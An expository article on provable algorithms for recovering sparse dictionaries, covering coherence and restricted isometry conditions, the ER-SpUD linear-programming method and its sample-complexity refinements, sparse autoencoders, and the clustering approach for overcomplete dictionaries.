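# Provable polynomial-time algorithms for recovering overcomplete sparse dictionaries

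## The recovery problem and what a guarantee must state

Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering a fixed but hidden set of directions, called atoms, from data vectors that are each a weighted sum of a few atoms. The learner sees only the sums and has to work out both the atoms and the weights. The dictionary is the matrix whose columns are the atoms. In neuroscience, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, modelled cells of the visual cortex as a code in which any one natural image activates only a few units. Engineers used learned dictionaries to compress and repair images. More recently, to study how language models work internally, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, small neural networks with much the same aim, on the models' activations.

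Practical methods date back to the 1990s, but proofs came much later. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee, for dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Results for larger dictionaries followed, each under its own assumptions, and comparing them requires a shared vocabulary.

Each sample is a vector y = Ax in n dimensions, where the dictionary A is an n × m matrix and x has m coefficients, only k of them nonzero. The columns of A, written a₁, …, aₘ, have length one and are called atoms. The support of a sample is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. Stacking p samples side by side gives Y = AX. A dictionary is complete when it is square and invertible (m = n) and overcomplete when m exceeds n.

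### A dictionary with three atoms

In a small example with n = 2 and m = 3, the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and every sample uses one atom (k = 1). The code x = (0, 0, 5) produces y = (3, 4), and x = (−2, 0, 0) produces y = (−2, 0). A plot of a few dozen such samples shows three lines through the origin, one along each atom. If k = 2 instead, any two of the atoms span the plane, so the samples can land anywhere. Any two non-parallel directions then explain all of them, so this level of sparsity is not enough to identify the atoms.

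Data between these extremes can still be informative. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) generated 1,000 points in the plane from two nearly perpendicular atoms, with each coefficient nonzero with probability 0.7. On average, 42% of such points lie on exactly one of the two atoms' lines and 49% lie off both. They scored every candidate pair of directions by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients needed to reproduce the data. The score had its minima only at the true pair, in either order.

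No amount of data can determine the order, signs or scale of the atoms. Swapping two atoms along with their coefficients leaves y unchanged, as does flipping an atom's sign, since 5a₃ = (−5)(−a₃), or rescaling it, since 5a₃ = 2.5 × (2a₃). Requiring atoms to have length one removes the scale ambiguity but leaves order and sign, so a dictionary of m atoms has m! × 2ᵐ equivalent versions, or 48 for three atoms. Theorems therefore measure column-wise error, which is the largest distance between an estimated atom and its true counterpart after the best reordering and sign changes.

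The ambiguities also explain some of the difficulty. A and −A fit the data equally well, and their midpoint is the zero matrix, which fits nothing. Standard optimization methods reliably minimize convex functions, but any convex function minimized at both A and −A is also minimized at zero. So no convex function of A can have exactly the true dictionaries as its minimizers.

### Half the answer gives the other half

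If the coefficients X are known, ordinary least squares gives the dictionary A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, provided the samples are varied enough for the inverse to exist.

Suppose instead that A is known. For a complete dictionary, x is just A⁻¹y. For an overcomplete one, infinitely many x give the same y, and finding the sparse one is called sparse recovery. This problem is NP-hard in general, as Candes and Tao (2004) note in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. For well-behaved dictionaries, one can use basis pursuit, which chooses, among all x with Ax = y, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). This is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. In the small example, y = (3, 4) equals both 5a₃ and 3a₁ + 4a₂. The first solution has ℓ1 norm 5 and the second has ℓ1 norm 7, and basis pursuit correctly returns the first.

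When both the dictionary and the sparse coefficients are unknown, the step that estimates each one needs the other as input. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) calls this a "cyclic dependence", and much of the theory consists of ways to break it.

### How sparse is sparse enough when A is known

The easier problem supplies the yardsticks for the harder one. They depend on how far the atoms are from being perpendicular.

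The simplest measure is coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is zero for perpendicular atoms and 0.8 in the three-atom example, because of a₂ and a₃. A dictionary is μ-incoherent when its coherence is at most μ/√n; Arora and colleagues call it simply incoherent when μ grows no faster than log n. The classical result, which Cai and Jiang (2011) review in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, is that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x exactly if

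(2k − 1) × coherence < 1.

The three-atom dictionary satisfies the condition at k = 1 and fails it at k = 2, as it should. The condition is also sharp, because some dictionaries at equality have k-sparse codes that no method can recover. When the coherence is μ/√n, the condition allows up to about √n/(2μ) nonzero coefficients.

Cai and Jiang proved that the coherence of a random dictionary approaches 2√(log m / n), where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, which is sixteen times overcomplete, the coherence is about 0.104, so μ is about 6.7 and the condition allows k up to 5. The Welch bound, a lower bound on the coherence of any matrix with unit columns, is about 0.015 at this size, and even for a dictionary that reached it, the condition would allow k only up to 33. Once a dictionary is substantially overcomplete, coherence arguments cannot handle k beyond the order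 of √n.

Candes and Tao introduced a weaker requirement that reaches much further, the restricted isometry property (RIP). Let δₖ be the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzeros. A dictionary has the RIP when δₖ is small: it nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector, even though its columns as a whole are heavily dependent. Uniqueness follows in two lines. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same y, their difference would be a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzeros that A sends to zero, and δ₂ₖ < 1 rules that out. A somewhat stronger condition, for which δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1/4 is enough, makes basis pursuit find the code. Random Gaussian matrices meet it with high probability once n is at least a constant times k log(m/k). Read the other way, k can be nearly linear in n.

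Coherence and RIP thus give very different guarantees for the same random matrix because the bound connecting them is loose. That bound comes from Gershgorin's circle theorem, which limits δₖ to at most (k − 1) times the coherence, as though every pair of atoms overlapped as much as the worst pair and all the overlaps reinforced one another. In a random matrix, most overlaps are smaller and their signs are mixed. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) points out that the argument misses the resulting cancellations, so its failure beyond √n is not evidence that RIP fails there.

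RIP is much harder to check than coherence. At the size above, checking coherence means computing about two billion inner products, while checking RIP directly means examining some 10²² subsets of atoms, even at k = 5. It is also hard to construct a matrix that is certain to satisfy RIP. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) describes how most explicit constructions reach only k of about √n, a limit known as the square-root bottleneck, while random ones reach almost n. A construction in *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* (2026), whose m is the dimension n here, reaches roughly n^(2/3). Someone designing a measurement device can draw a random matrix that almost certainly satisfies RIP, but dictionary learning has to work with whatever A generated the data, and a theorem that assumes RIP then relies on a condition that is very hard to verify.

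The constants in a guarantee also matter. For dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, Candes and Tao's proof covers k up to 0.023% of m in the limit of large matrices. With n = 10,000 and m = 20,000, that is 4 nonzeros, fewer than the 8 that coherence gives for a random dictionary of the same size. In their experiments, basis pursuit kept working up to about 17% of m, or 3,400 nonzeros. They call their own bounds "overly pessimistic". Since the proof and the experiments differ by nearly three orders of magnitude, a theorem with an unspecified constant may cover far fewer nonzeros than the algorithm can handle in practice.

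Neither threshold is a strict limit on dictionary learning, because a learner can average over many samples and could in principle find A even when no single sample can be decoded. Still, √n/(2μ) and "nearly linear in n" are the natural benchmarks. Arora and colleagues present the sparsity in their theorem as close to √n/(2μ), and in 2014 they listed the extension to RIP dictionaries as a major open problem.

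### The terms of a guarantee

"This algorithm recovers the dictionary" is not yet a mathematical claim. To become one it needs seven things filled in.

- Sparsity: how large k may be, as a function of n and m.
- Conditions on A. Incoherence and RIP are the usual ones. Some theorems need A to be square, which excludes the overcomplete case altogether.
- The distribution of the coefficients. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability θ (about k/m), and the nonzero ones are draws from a standard normal distribution. Spielman and colleagues also treat a Bernoulli-Subgaussian version, which allows other symmetric distributions with light tails, such as random signs. Arora and colleagues ask for less independence in the support, requiring only that small groups of atoms not appear together much more often than chance. In exchange they require nonzero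 coefficients to stay away from zero, which Gaussian ones do not.
- The number of samples p. There is a floor, because an atom that never appears cannot be learned, and seeing all m atoms takes about (1/θ) log m samples. With m = 65,536 and k = 5 that is roughly 145,000. Older uniqueness arguments wanted k + 1 samples for every possible support, which for 100 atoms and k = 5 means about 450 million.
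- The starting point. Some algorithms start from the data alone. Others need a warm start, a dictionary already within a stated column-wise error of the true one, and somebody has to supply it.
- The final error. Recovery may be exact, or accurate to any ε the user picks (at a cost in samples that grows like log(1/ε) or, much worse, like a power of 1/ε), or it may stop at a fixed error.
- Running time. Polynomial time means a fixed power of n; quasipolynomial time means n raised to a power of log n. Polynomial need not mean practical. One of Arora and colleagues' algorithms takes time proportional to p²n, up to logarithmic factors, and a million samples in 4,096 dimensions already make that about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

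Many valuable results leave some of these unspecified. A uniqueness theorem establishes that only one sparse factorization exists but gives no way to find it. Gribonval and Schnass proved that, for sufficiently incoherent complete dictionaries and Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the ℓ1 score once p is around m log m. An optimizer that starts close enough will converge to it, but the result does not show how to find such a starting point or whether an optimizer that starts elsewhere would get stuck in another local minimum.

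### Methods that worked without proof

The early algorithms, which predate this theory, all start from a guessed dictionary and alternate between computing sparse codes for it and using the codes to improve it. Olshausen and Field used small gradient steps for both halves. The method of optimal directions (MOD) found the codes with a faster pursuit algorithm, then solved directly for the least-squares dictionary given those codes. K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) updates one atom at a time. It takes the samples that currently use the atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and fits the remainder with a single direction by singular value decomposition, revising that atom's coefficients in the same step. Aharon and colleagues tested it on a planted random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, with 1,500 samples of three atoms each, and counted how many true atoms it recovered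 almost exactly. At k = 3 the coherence condition requires a coherence below 0.2, but two random directions in 20 dimensions typically overlap by about that much, so the test was outside what incoherence could guarantee even with A known. They also acknowledged that K-SVD can fall into local minima, and recommended replacing atoms that few samples use and removing near-duplicates. Arora and colleagues grant that these heuristics often work, but explain that proofs were hard to find because basis pursuit behaves erratically when the first guess is far from the truth, and because the iterations can drift to a dictionary too coherent for sparse recovery.

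### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the alternation with a single network trained by gradient descent. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, with the letters changed to match the notation here, an activation vector y passes through

z = σ(W_enc y + b_enc),  ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc is m × n, and σ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The code z corresponds to x, and the columns of the n × m decoder matrix W_dec correspond to the atoms. The standard training loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The decoder columns are held at length one so that the network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the atoms. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only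 the k largest entries of the code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives 32 to 150 as commonly reported values of k.

SAEs differ from classical dictionary learning in two ways that matter for the theory. First, basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every sample, whereas an SAE encoder applies only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. This lets SAEs scale to billions of tokens, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such a simple encoder may be unable to compute the codes that the classical theorems are about. Second, ReLU codes are never negative, so a direction that appears in the data with both signs needs two atoms, d and −d, which have the largest possible coherence.

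The case for using an overcomplete dictionary on a language model rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where no superposition exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from this hypothesis. They assumed that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth network features", and tried to learn a dictionary with an atom close to every one of them. This is a recovery goal with column-wise error, but they measured how interpretable the learned atoms were and how precisely they could be used to edit the model's behaviour.

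Even when learned directions reconstruct well and look meaningful, it matters whether they are the true ones, because researchers act on them. A researcher who labels an atom "deception" and then monitors or suppresses it assumes that the model's own computation uses that direction. If many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the label may describe little more than how the SAE divided up the data. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for uses such as steering and oversight. They define it as agreement between independent training runs on both the atoms and the codes, up to order and sign. Agreement on the atoms alone would not be enough, since they prove that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well while choosing different supports. In the three-atom example at k = 2, the vector (3, 4) has the codes (0,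 0, 5) and (3, 4, 0), and knowing A perfectly does not determine which one produced it.

SAE runs that differ only in their random seed often disagree on a large share of their atoms, and Barez and colleagues advise treating SAE features as one approximate decomposition among several. Even full agreement would not show that the atoms are correct, because two runs can share the same mistake, and for a real language model nobody has the true A to compare with. Evidence that a method recovers A must therefore come from theorems or from experiments on synthetic data, where the experimenter planted the dictionary.

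## Square dictionaries by linear programming: the ER-SpUD algorithm

Spielman and colleagues avoided the circular dependence between atoms and coefficients by recovering the coefficients before estimating any atoms. Their algorithm, Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries (ER-SpUD), handles complete dictionaries and noiseless data, Y = AX. It needs no warm start. It also doesn't require incoherence, so A can be any invertible matrix, even one whose atoms are nearly parallel.

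### Sparse rows in a known subspace

Row j of X lists how much of atom j each of the p samples contains. Since each coefficient is nonzero with probability θ, the row has about θp nonzero entries. Because Y = AX and X = A⁻¹Y, the rows of Y are weighted sums of the rows of X, and vice versa. The two sets of rows therefore span the same n-dimensional subspace, the row space of Y, which the learner can compute from the data. The remaining task is to find the rows of X in this subspace.

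The rows of X stand out because mixing them makes them less sparse. For example, with n = 100, θ = 0.05 and p = 2,303 (5n log n), each row has about 115 nonzeros. Two rows together occupy about 225 positions and overlap in only about 6. A weighted sum of the two can lose entries only where they overlap, so it keeps at least about 219 nonzeros, nearly twice as many as either row alone. Sums of more rows occupy even more positions, and random coefficients rarely cancel in many places at once.

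Spielman and colleagues proved that if p exceeds a constant times n log n, then with high probability every row of X has at most (10/9)θp nonzeros, while every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)θp. The n sparsest directions in the row space are then exactly the rows of X. Any factorization Y = A′X′ in which no row of X′ has more nonzeros than the densest row of X must therefore be the original, up to order and scale. The theorem covers θ from 1/n up to a constant, so a sample may use a fixed fraction of all the atoms. When θ is near 1/n, this sample size matches, up to a constant, the lower bound of (1/θ) log m for any method.

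### The linear program

The uniqueness proof suggests a search: among all nonzero w, find the one for which wᵀY has the fewest nonzeros. Neither the count of nonzeros nor the condition w ≠ 0 is convex. Spielman and colleagues replaced the count with the ℓ1 norm and the condition with a single linear equation:

minimize ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

Here r is a fixed vector that the algorithm has to choose. The equation rules out w = 0 and fixes the scale of the answer, which is otherwise arbitrary. The resulting problem is a linear program.

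A change of variables shows when the program returns a row of X. Let z = Aᵀw and b = A⁻¹r. Then wᵀY = wᵀAX = zᵀX, and rᵀw = bᵀAᵀw = bᵀz, so the program is equivalent to

minimize ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1.

This second version is easier to analyse, although nobody can solve it directly because X and b are unknown. The program returns a multiple of row j of X exactly when the only nonzero entry of the optimal z is in position j.

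Suppose X preserved the ℓ1 norm up to a constant factor, so that ‖zᵀX‖₁ = c‖z‖₁ for every z. The program would then minimize ‖z‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1, and the solution would put all the weight on the largest entry of b. With b = (0, 2, 0, −0.5, 0), the vector z = (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has ℓ1 norm 0.5, whereas using only the fourth position gives a norm of 2, so the program would return row 2.

An actual X preserves the ℓ1 norm only approximately, so the largest entry of b must be clearly larger than the others in absolute value. If b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), rows 2 and 4 of X give about the same objective value, and so does any average of them. A few cancellations where the rows overlap can then give a mixture a lower objective value than either row. The analysis therefore requires the second-largest entry of b to be at most 1 − γ times the largest in absolute value, where γ measures the margin.

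### Choosing r

An earlier algorithm by Gottlieb and Neylon used the same kind of linear constraint but took r from the standard basis vectors. This makes b a column of A⁻¹, so the margin depends on the dictionary and can be zero. For example, if A is a Hadamard matrix scaled to have unit columns, its columns are perpendicular and its entries are all ±1/√n. Its inverse is therefore its transpose, so every entry of b has the same absolute value and the algorithm provably fails.

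ER-SpUD takes r from the data. If r is the sample y = Ax, then b = A⁻¹y = x, the sparse code of that sample. The second program then doesn't depend on the dictionary, so A can be any invertible matrix. With Gaussian coefficients, the largest entry of x in magnitude usually exceeds the second-largest by enough for the program to recover a row of X.

When all nonzero coefficients are ±1, they tie in magnitude, so there is no margin. The two-column version of ER-SpUD therefore sets r to the sum of two samples. If their codes are (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), then b = (0, 2, 1, −1, 0), and the shared atom has twice the weight of any other. This works when the two samples share exactly one atom, with the same sign.

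The single-column version solves one program for each sample. The two-column version pairs the samples at random and solves one program for each of the p/2 pairs. Some programs return mixtures of rows of X, so a greedy algorithm then goes through the outputs from sparsest to densest, keeping each one that is linearly independent of those already kept, until it has n. These are the rows of X up to scale, and solving linear equations gives the dictionary.

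### Why the guarantee stops near √n nonzeros

Let J be the support of b. The proof first shows that the optimal z is zero outside J. Write z as z₀ + z₁, where z₀ is the part on J and z₁ is the rest. Since b is zero outside J, z₀ satisfies the constraint by itself, so z₁ can be dropped if doing so lowers the objective. In samples that use no atom of J, z₀ contributes nothing, so dropping z₁ removes the whole contribution to the objective. In the other samples, dropping z₁ can raise the objective by at most the size of z₁'s contribution there. Dropping z₁ therefore lowers the objective when clearly fewer than half of the samples use an atom of J. A given sample does so with probability at most θ|J|, and the proof requires |J| ≤ 1/(8θ), which keeps the share below a quarter with high probability. But J comes from one or two samples, so it has on the order of θn members. Both conditions can hold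 only if θ²n is below a constant, so θ can be at most of order 1/√n.

Most samples use at most one of the atoms remaining in J. The corresponding rows of X therefore seldom overlap, which limits cancellation, so X nearly preserves the ℓ1 norm on J. The argument about the largest entry then holds if θ|J| < γ/8. For a single Gaussian column, γ is about 1/log n, which tightens the limit on θ to order 1/√(n log n). For a good pair of columns, γ = 1/2, which removes the extra logarithmic factor from the limit.

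Spielman and colleagues proved that, with p at least a constant times n² log² n, the single-column version recovers every row when the coefficients are Bernoulli-Gaussian and θ lies between 2/n and α/√(n log n), for some small constant α. The two-column version allows Bernoulli-Subgaussian coefficients and θ up to α/√n. Recovery is exact, and the failure probability shrinks like p⁻¹⁰. For n = 4,096, if the unspecified constants were one, the single-column theorem would allow about 22 nonzeros per sample and the two-column theorem 64, and both would require more than a billion samples.

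The program itself fails on denser samples. When r is a single Gaussian sample, one candidate solution puts all the weight on the largest entry of b, which is about √(log n). Its objective value is about θp/√(log n), up to constants. A second candidate spreads the weight evenly over the support of b, with signs to match, giving z = sign(b)/‖b‖₁. Another sample shares about θ²n atoms with that support, and their random signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum of size about θ√n. Dividing by ‖b‖₁, which is about θn, and adding over all samples gives an objective value of about p/√n. Once θ exceeds a constant times √(log n / n), or about √(n log n) nonzeros per sample, the second candidate has the smaller objective value and the program does not return a row.

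Spielman and colleagues proved that above this level a single-column program almost surely recovers no row, and noted that nearly the same proof works for sums of two columns. At n = 4,096 the level is about 185 nonzeros, again ignoring constants. More data cannot help, because both objective values grow in proportion to p. But the factorization is still unique in this regime, and Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, recovered complete dictionaries at a constant θ by replacing the linear program with a nonconvex problem. For square dictionaries, the limit therefore comes from the linear-programming method.

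### From n² samples to n log n

Spielman and colleagues conjectured that their algorithm needs only about n log n samples, which is enough to make the factorization unique, but two parts of their proof required n² samples.

One is the claim that ‖vᵀX‖₁ stays close to its average for all vectors v. The standard proof takes a fine grid of vectors and adds up the probabilities that the claim fails at each point. The grid has about e^(n log n) points, and the claim fails at each with probability around e^(−cp/n), so p has to exceed roughly n² log n. Luh and Vu (2015), in *Dictionary Learning with Few Samples and Matrix Concentration*, observed that the claim tends to fail at neighbouring points together, so the sum counts nearly the same event many times. By grouping the points into clusters at a series of scales, they reduced the required p to about n log⁴ n and concluded that ER-SpUD succeeds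 with that many samples.

That conclusion does not hold in general, because the proof also depends on the random pairing of samples. For every atom, the two-column version requires at least one pair in which both samples use that atom. With n = 1,000, θ = 2/n and p = 5n log n, there are about 17,000 random pairs, and the chance that both samples in a pair use a given atom is four in a million. The expected number of such pairs per atom is therefore 0.07.

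Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, used this to prove that the algorithm can fail. Suppose the nonzero coefficients are ±1 and consider the atom that the most samples use. Its row has the most nonzeros and hence the largest ℓ1 norm, which is the quantity each program minimizes. If no random pair shares that atom, every program can reach a lower objective with another atom, which either has weight 2 in b or has equal weight and a row with smaller norm. With roughly log n nonzeros per sample, the original two-column algorithm fails with high probability until p is nearly n², and even a success probability of one over a polynomial in n takes about n^1.99 samples. Błasiok and Nelson also found a gap in how Luh and Vu applied their concentration bound. The proof needs the bound to hold for a huge number of submatrices of X simultaneously,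 but Luh and Vu had shown only that the failure probability for one matrix tends to zero. Błasiok and Nelson thought the n log⁴ n result could probably still be proved for Gaussian coefficients.

Trying every pair of samples fixes this. In the example above, it raises the number of useful pairs per atom from 0.07 to about 2,400. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, and Błasiok and Nelson independently proved that this version succeeds with a constant times n log n samples, for θ up to order 1/√n. Both also avoided the problem with submatrices by requiring the bound only for the vectors b that arise from pairs of samples, of which there are fewer than p². Adamczak proved a success probability of at least 1 − 1/p, while Błasiok and Nelson allow any failure probability δ, using n log(n/δ) samples.

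| Result | Choice of r | Nonzero coefficients | Largest θ, up to constants | Samples, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | each sample | Gaussian | 1/√(n log n) | n² log² n |
| Spielman and colleagues | p/2 random pairs | subgaussian | 1/√n | n² log² n |
| Adamczak; Błasiok and Nelson | all pairs | subgaussian | 1/√n | n log n |

Saving data this way means solving many more linear programs. For n = 1,000 and p = 5n log n, there are about 600 million pairs, each with its own program, which is impractical.

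For the sparsest data, with θ = c/n, Luh and Vu found a method that needs no optimization and also needs only order n log n samples. It groups samples that are multiples of one another and returns the direction of every group with more than two members. Many samples use exactly one atom, so every atom has such a group, while three samples that each use several atoms are almost never multiples of one another. Their implementation easily handled n = 500 on a laptop.

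### Simulations

Spielman and colleagues tested ER-SpUD on random Gaussian dictionaries with n from 10 to 60 and k from 1 to 10, using 5n log n samples. At n = 60 that is about 1,200 samples, a fiftieth of n² log² n. They compared ER-SpUD with K-SVD, an online dictionary learning method, Gottlieb and Neylon's algorithm, and the relative Newton method for source separation. They averaged the relative error over ten trials.

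The most successful method was a variant of ER-SpUD that finds rows one at a time and projects out each solution before looking for the next. It solved almost every case except n = 10 with k of 6 or more. It succeeded on some samples with more than √n nonzeros, so the asymptotic limit poorly predicts where it fails at these sizes. The standard greedy version had a sharp boundary between nearly exact answers and failure. Relative Newton handled denser samples when n was small, but was less accurate than greedy ER-SpUD as n grew. K-SVD and the online method sometimes got stuck in local optima even on fairly sparse problems, although the comparison used the best of five random starts for each.

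Luh and Vu ran the two-column version with ±1 coefficients over the same range of n and k, and found that increasing the sample size from 5n log n to 5n² log² n made little difference. Most of these problems are too small to expose the flaw in random pairing, so the result is weak support for the original conjecture. At n = 60 and k = 5, even the smaller sample gives each atom about four useful pairs.

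### Noise and extra atoms

Spielman and colleagues noted that their result is limited to square A and data that equal AX exactly. If noise E is added, even the ideal w, a row of A⁻¹, produces a row of X plus wᵀE. The noise removes the exact zeros, so counting nonzeros no longer separates true rows from mixtures. A nearly singular dictionary makes this worse because its inverse has large entries that amplify the noise. The conditioning of A does not matter in the noiseless theorem.

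Luh and Vu handle dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions by adding random columns to A until it is square, and matching random sparse rows to X. The learner can do this without knowing A, by generating the extra columns B and rows Z and adding BZ to the data.

No similar trick works for overcomplete dictionaries, which Arora and colleagues describe as the usual case in applications. The row space of Y consists of the vectors zᵀX with z = Aᵀw, so it contains row j of X only if some w has a nonzero inner product with atom j and is perpendicular to all the others. When m exceeds n, the other atoms normally span the whole space, and only w = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. With the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, w = (1, 0) eliminates row 2 but returns row 1 plus 0.6 times row 3, and no other w isolates a single row. If the atoms are in general position, a nonzero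 w is perpendicular to at most n − 1 of them, so every nonzero vector in the row space mixes at least m − n + 1 rows of X. For n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, that is 61,441 rows.

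## Overcomplete dictionaries by clustering samples that share an atom

ER-SpUD searches the row space of Y for the rows of X, but that space no longer contains them when the dictionary is overcomplete. Arora and colleagues instead worked with the columns of Y, which are the samples. For each atom, their algorithm first finds all the samples that use it, without needing an estimate of the atom. The atom is then fairly easy to estimate because it is the only direction those samples all share.

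### Testing whether two samples share an atom

Take two samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ with supports S and S′. Their inner product is

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xᵢx′ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over i in S and j in S′.

Suppose the nonzero coefficients are ±1 with random signs. If the supports are disjoint, each of the k² terms in ⟨y, y′⟩ involves two different atoms and is at most μ/√n in size. The random signs make most of these terms cancel, so the sum is of order kμ/√n, not k²μ/√n. If the samples share exactly one atom, the sum also contains xᵢx′ᵢ⟨aᵢ, aᵢ⟩, which is 1 or −1. The algorithm connects two samples by an edge whenever |⟨y, y′⟩| > 1/2, which gives what Arora and colleagues call the connection graph.

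The table shows how well this works for a random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, assuming the unwanted terms are normally distributed. Two random atoms typically overlap by 1/√n, well below the maximum μ/√n, so the unwanted terms add up to about k/√n.

| k | Typical size of unwanted terms | Chance of an edge, no shared atom | Chance of an edge, one shared atom | Edges that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
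| 5 | 0.08 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 100% | under one in a million |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 11% | 95% | 95% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 62% | 76% | 93% |

False edges outnumber true ones long before k reaches √n = 64, because few pairs of samples share an atom. At k = 10 only about one pair in 660 does, so an error rate of 0.14% produces nearly as many false edges as true ones. At k = 64, 93% of the edges are false, barely less than the 94% of all pairs that have disjoint supports, so an edge is almost no evidence that two samples share an atom.

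More samples do not help, because they leave the inner product of any given pair unchanged. They also make the requirement slightly stricter, since the proof needs every edge among about p² pairs to be correct. Arora and colleagues bound the chance of a false edge with the Hanson-Wright inequality, a tail bound for sums of products of independent variables. The bound is small enough for all pairs at once when k is below a constant times √n/(μ log n). Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, give the same reason why thresholding fails beyond √n, and exceed that limit by using the correlations as weights in a covariance matrix.

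Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, point to a second obstacle. Clustering relies on two random supports sharing at most a constant number of atoms, and on average they share k²/m. When m is close to n, this average also exceeds one once k passes about √n. With 65,536 atoms, it stays below one until k = 256, so for heavily overcomplete dictionaries the unwanted terms become a problem first.

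The graph also misses some true edges, because when two samples share two atoms, the atoms' contributions can be 1 and −1 and cancel. The clustering step can tolerate such missing edges, provided there are no false ones.

### Clusters that overlap

The cluster of atom i is the set of samples that use it, about pk/m of them. Each sample belongs to k clusters, one for each atom in its support. An edge between two samples means that they share some atom, but it doesn't identify which. Three samples with supports {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} are all connected to one another because they share atom 1. Three samples with supports {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are also all connected, but no atom is common to all three.

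Lecture notes by Arora and Simchowitz (2015) treat this as a problem of finding overlapping communities in a network, such as a social network where each person belongs to several circles of friends. Existing algorithms for that problem were too slow here because their running time was quasipolynomial in k, the number of communities per member.

Arora and colleagues instead decide whether three samples share an atom by counting the other samples connected to all three. If the three share atom i, any fourth sample that uses atom i and none of their other atoms is connected to each of them. A fourth sample meets this condition with probability close to k/m.

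Now suppose no atom is common to all three. A fourth sample has k²/m atoms in common with any one of them on average, so it touches all three, at a different atom each time, with probability about (k²/m)³. There is a cheaper way when two of the three supports overlap, as in the first triangle above: one atom of the fourth sample covers two of the three, and a second atom covers the remaining one. For each overlapping atom, the probability of this is about k³/m², which is well below k/m as long as k² is well below m. The count therefore separates the two cases when

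(k²/m)³ ≪ k/m, that is, k⁵ ≪ m², or k ≪ m^(2/5).

With m = 4,096 and k = 10, a fourth sample is connected to all three samples with probability 0.24% if the three share an atom, and 0.0015% if it has to overlap with each one separately. At k = 28, which is about m^(2/5), both probabilities are 0.7%, so counting the samples connected to all three no longer distinguishes the two cases.

How much this limit matters depends on how overcomplete the dictionary is. For m = 65,536, m^(2/5) is 84, but with n = 4,096 the connection graph fails before that limit is reached. Ignoring constants and the factor μ log n, the m^(2/5) limit is the tighter of the two only when m is less than n^(5/4), which is 32,768 here.

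The algorithm picks a random edge (u, v) and collects every sample w for which u, v and w have at least pk/(10m) common neighbours. If u and v share only atom i, the collected set is exactly the cluster of atom i. If they share two atoms, the set contains both clusters, so the algorithm deletes any set whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller set. A random edge singles out a given atom with probability of order 1/m, and about m log² m random edges are enough to find every atom.

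### Testing more than three samples

The same calculation works for ℓ samples. If they share an atom, a new sample is connected to all of them with probability about k/m. If they do not, it has to touch ℓ supports, with probability about (k²/m)^ℓ. The condition (k²/m)^ℓ ≪ k/m rearranges to k^(2ℓ−1) ≪ m^(ℓ−1), or

k ≪ m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)).

The exponent is 2/5 for ℓ = 3, 3/7 for ℓ = 4 and 4/9 for ℓ = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as ℓ grows. For m = 4,096, the corresponding limits on k are about 28, 35 and 40, compared with √m = 64. At k = 28, where three samples were not enough, the probability that a new sample's support intersects all five supports is 0.026% if the five are unrelated and 0.7% if they share an atom.

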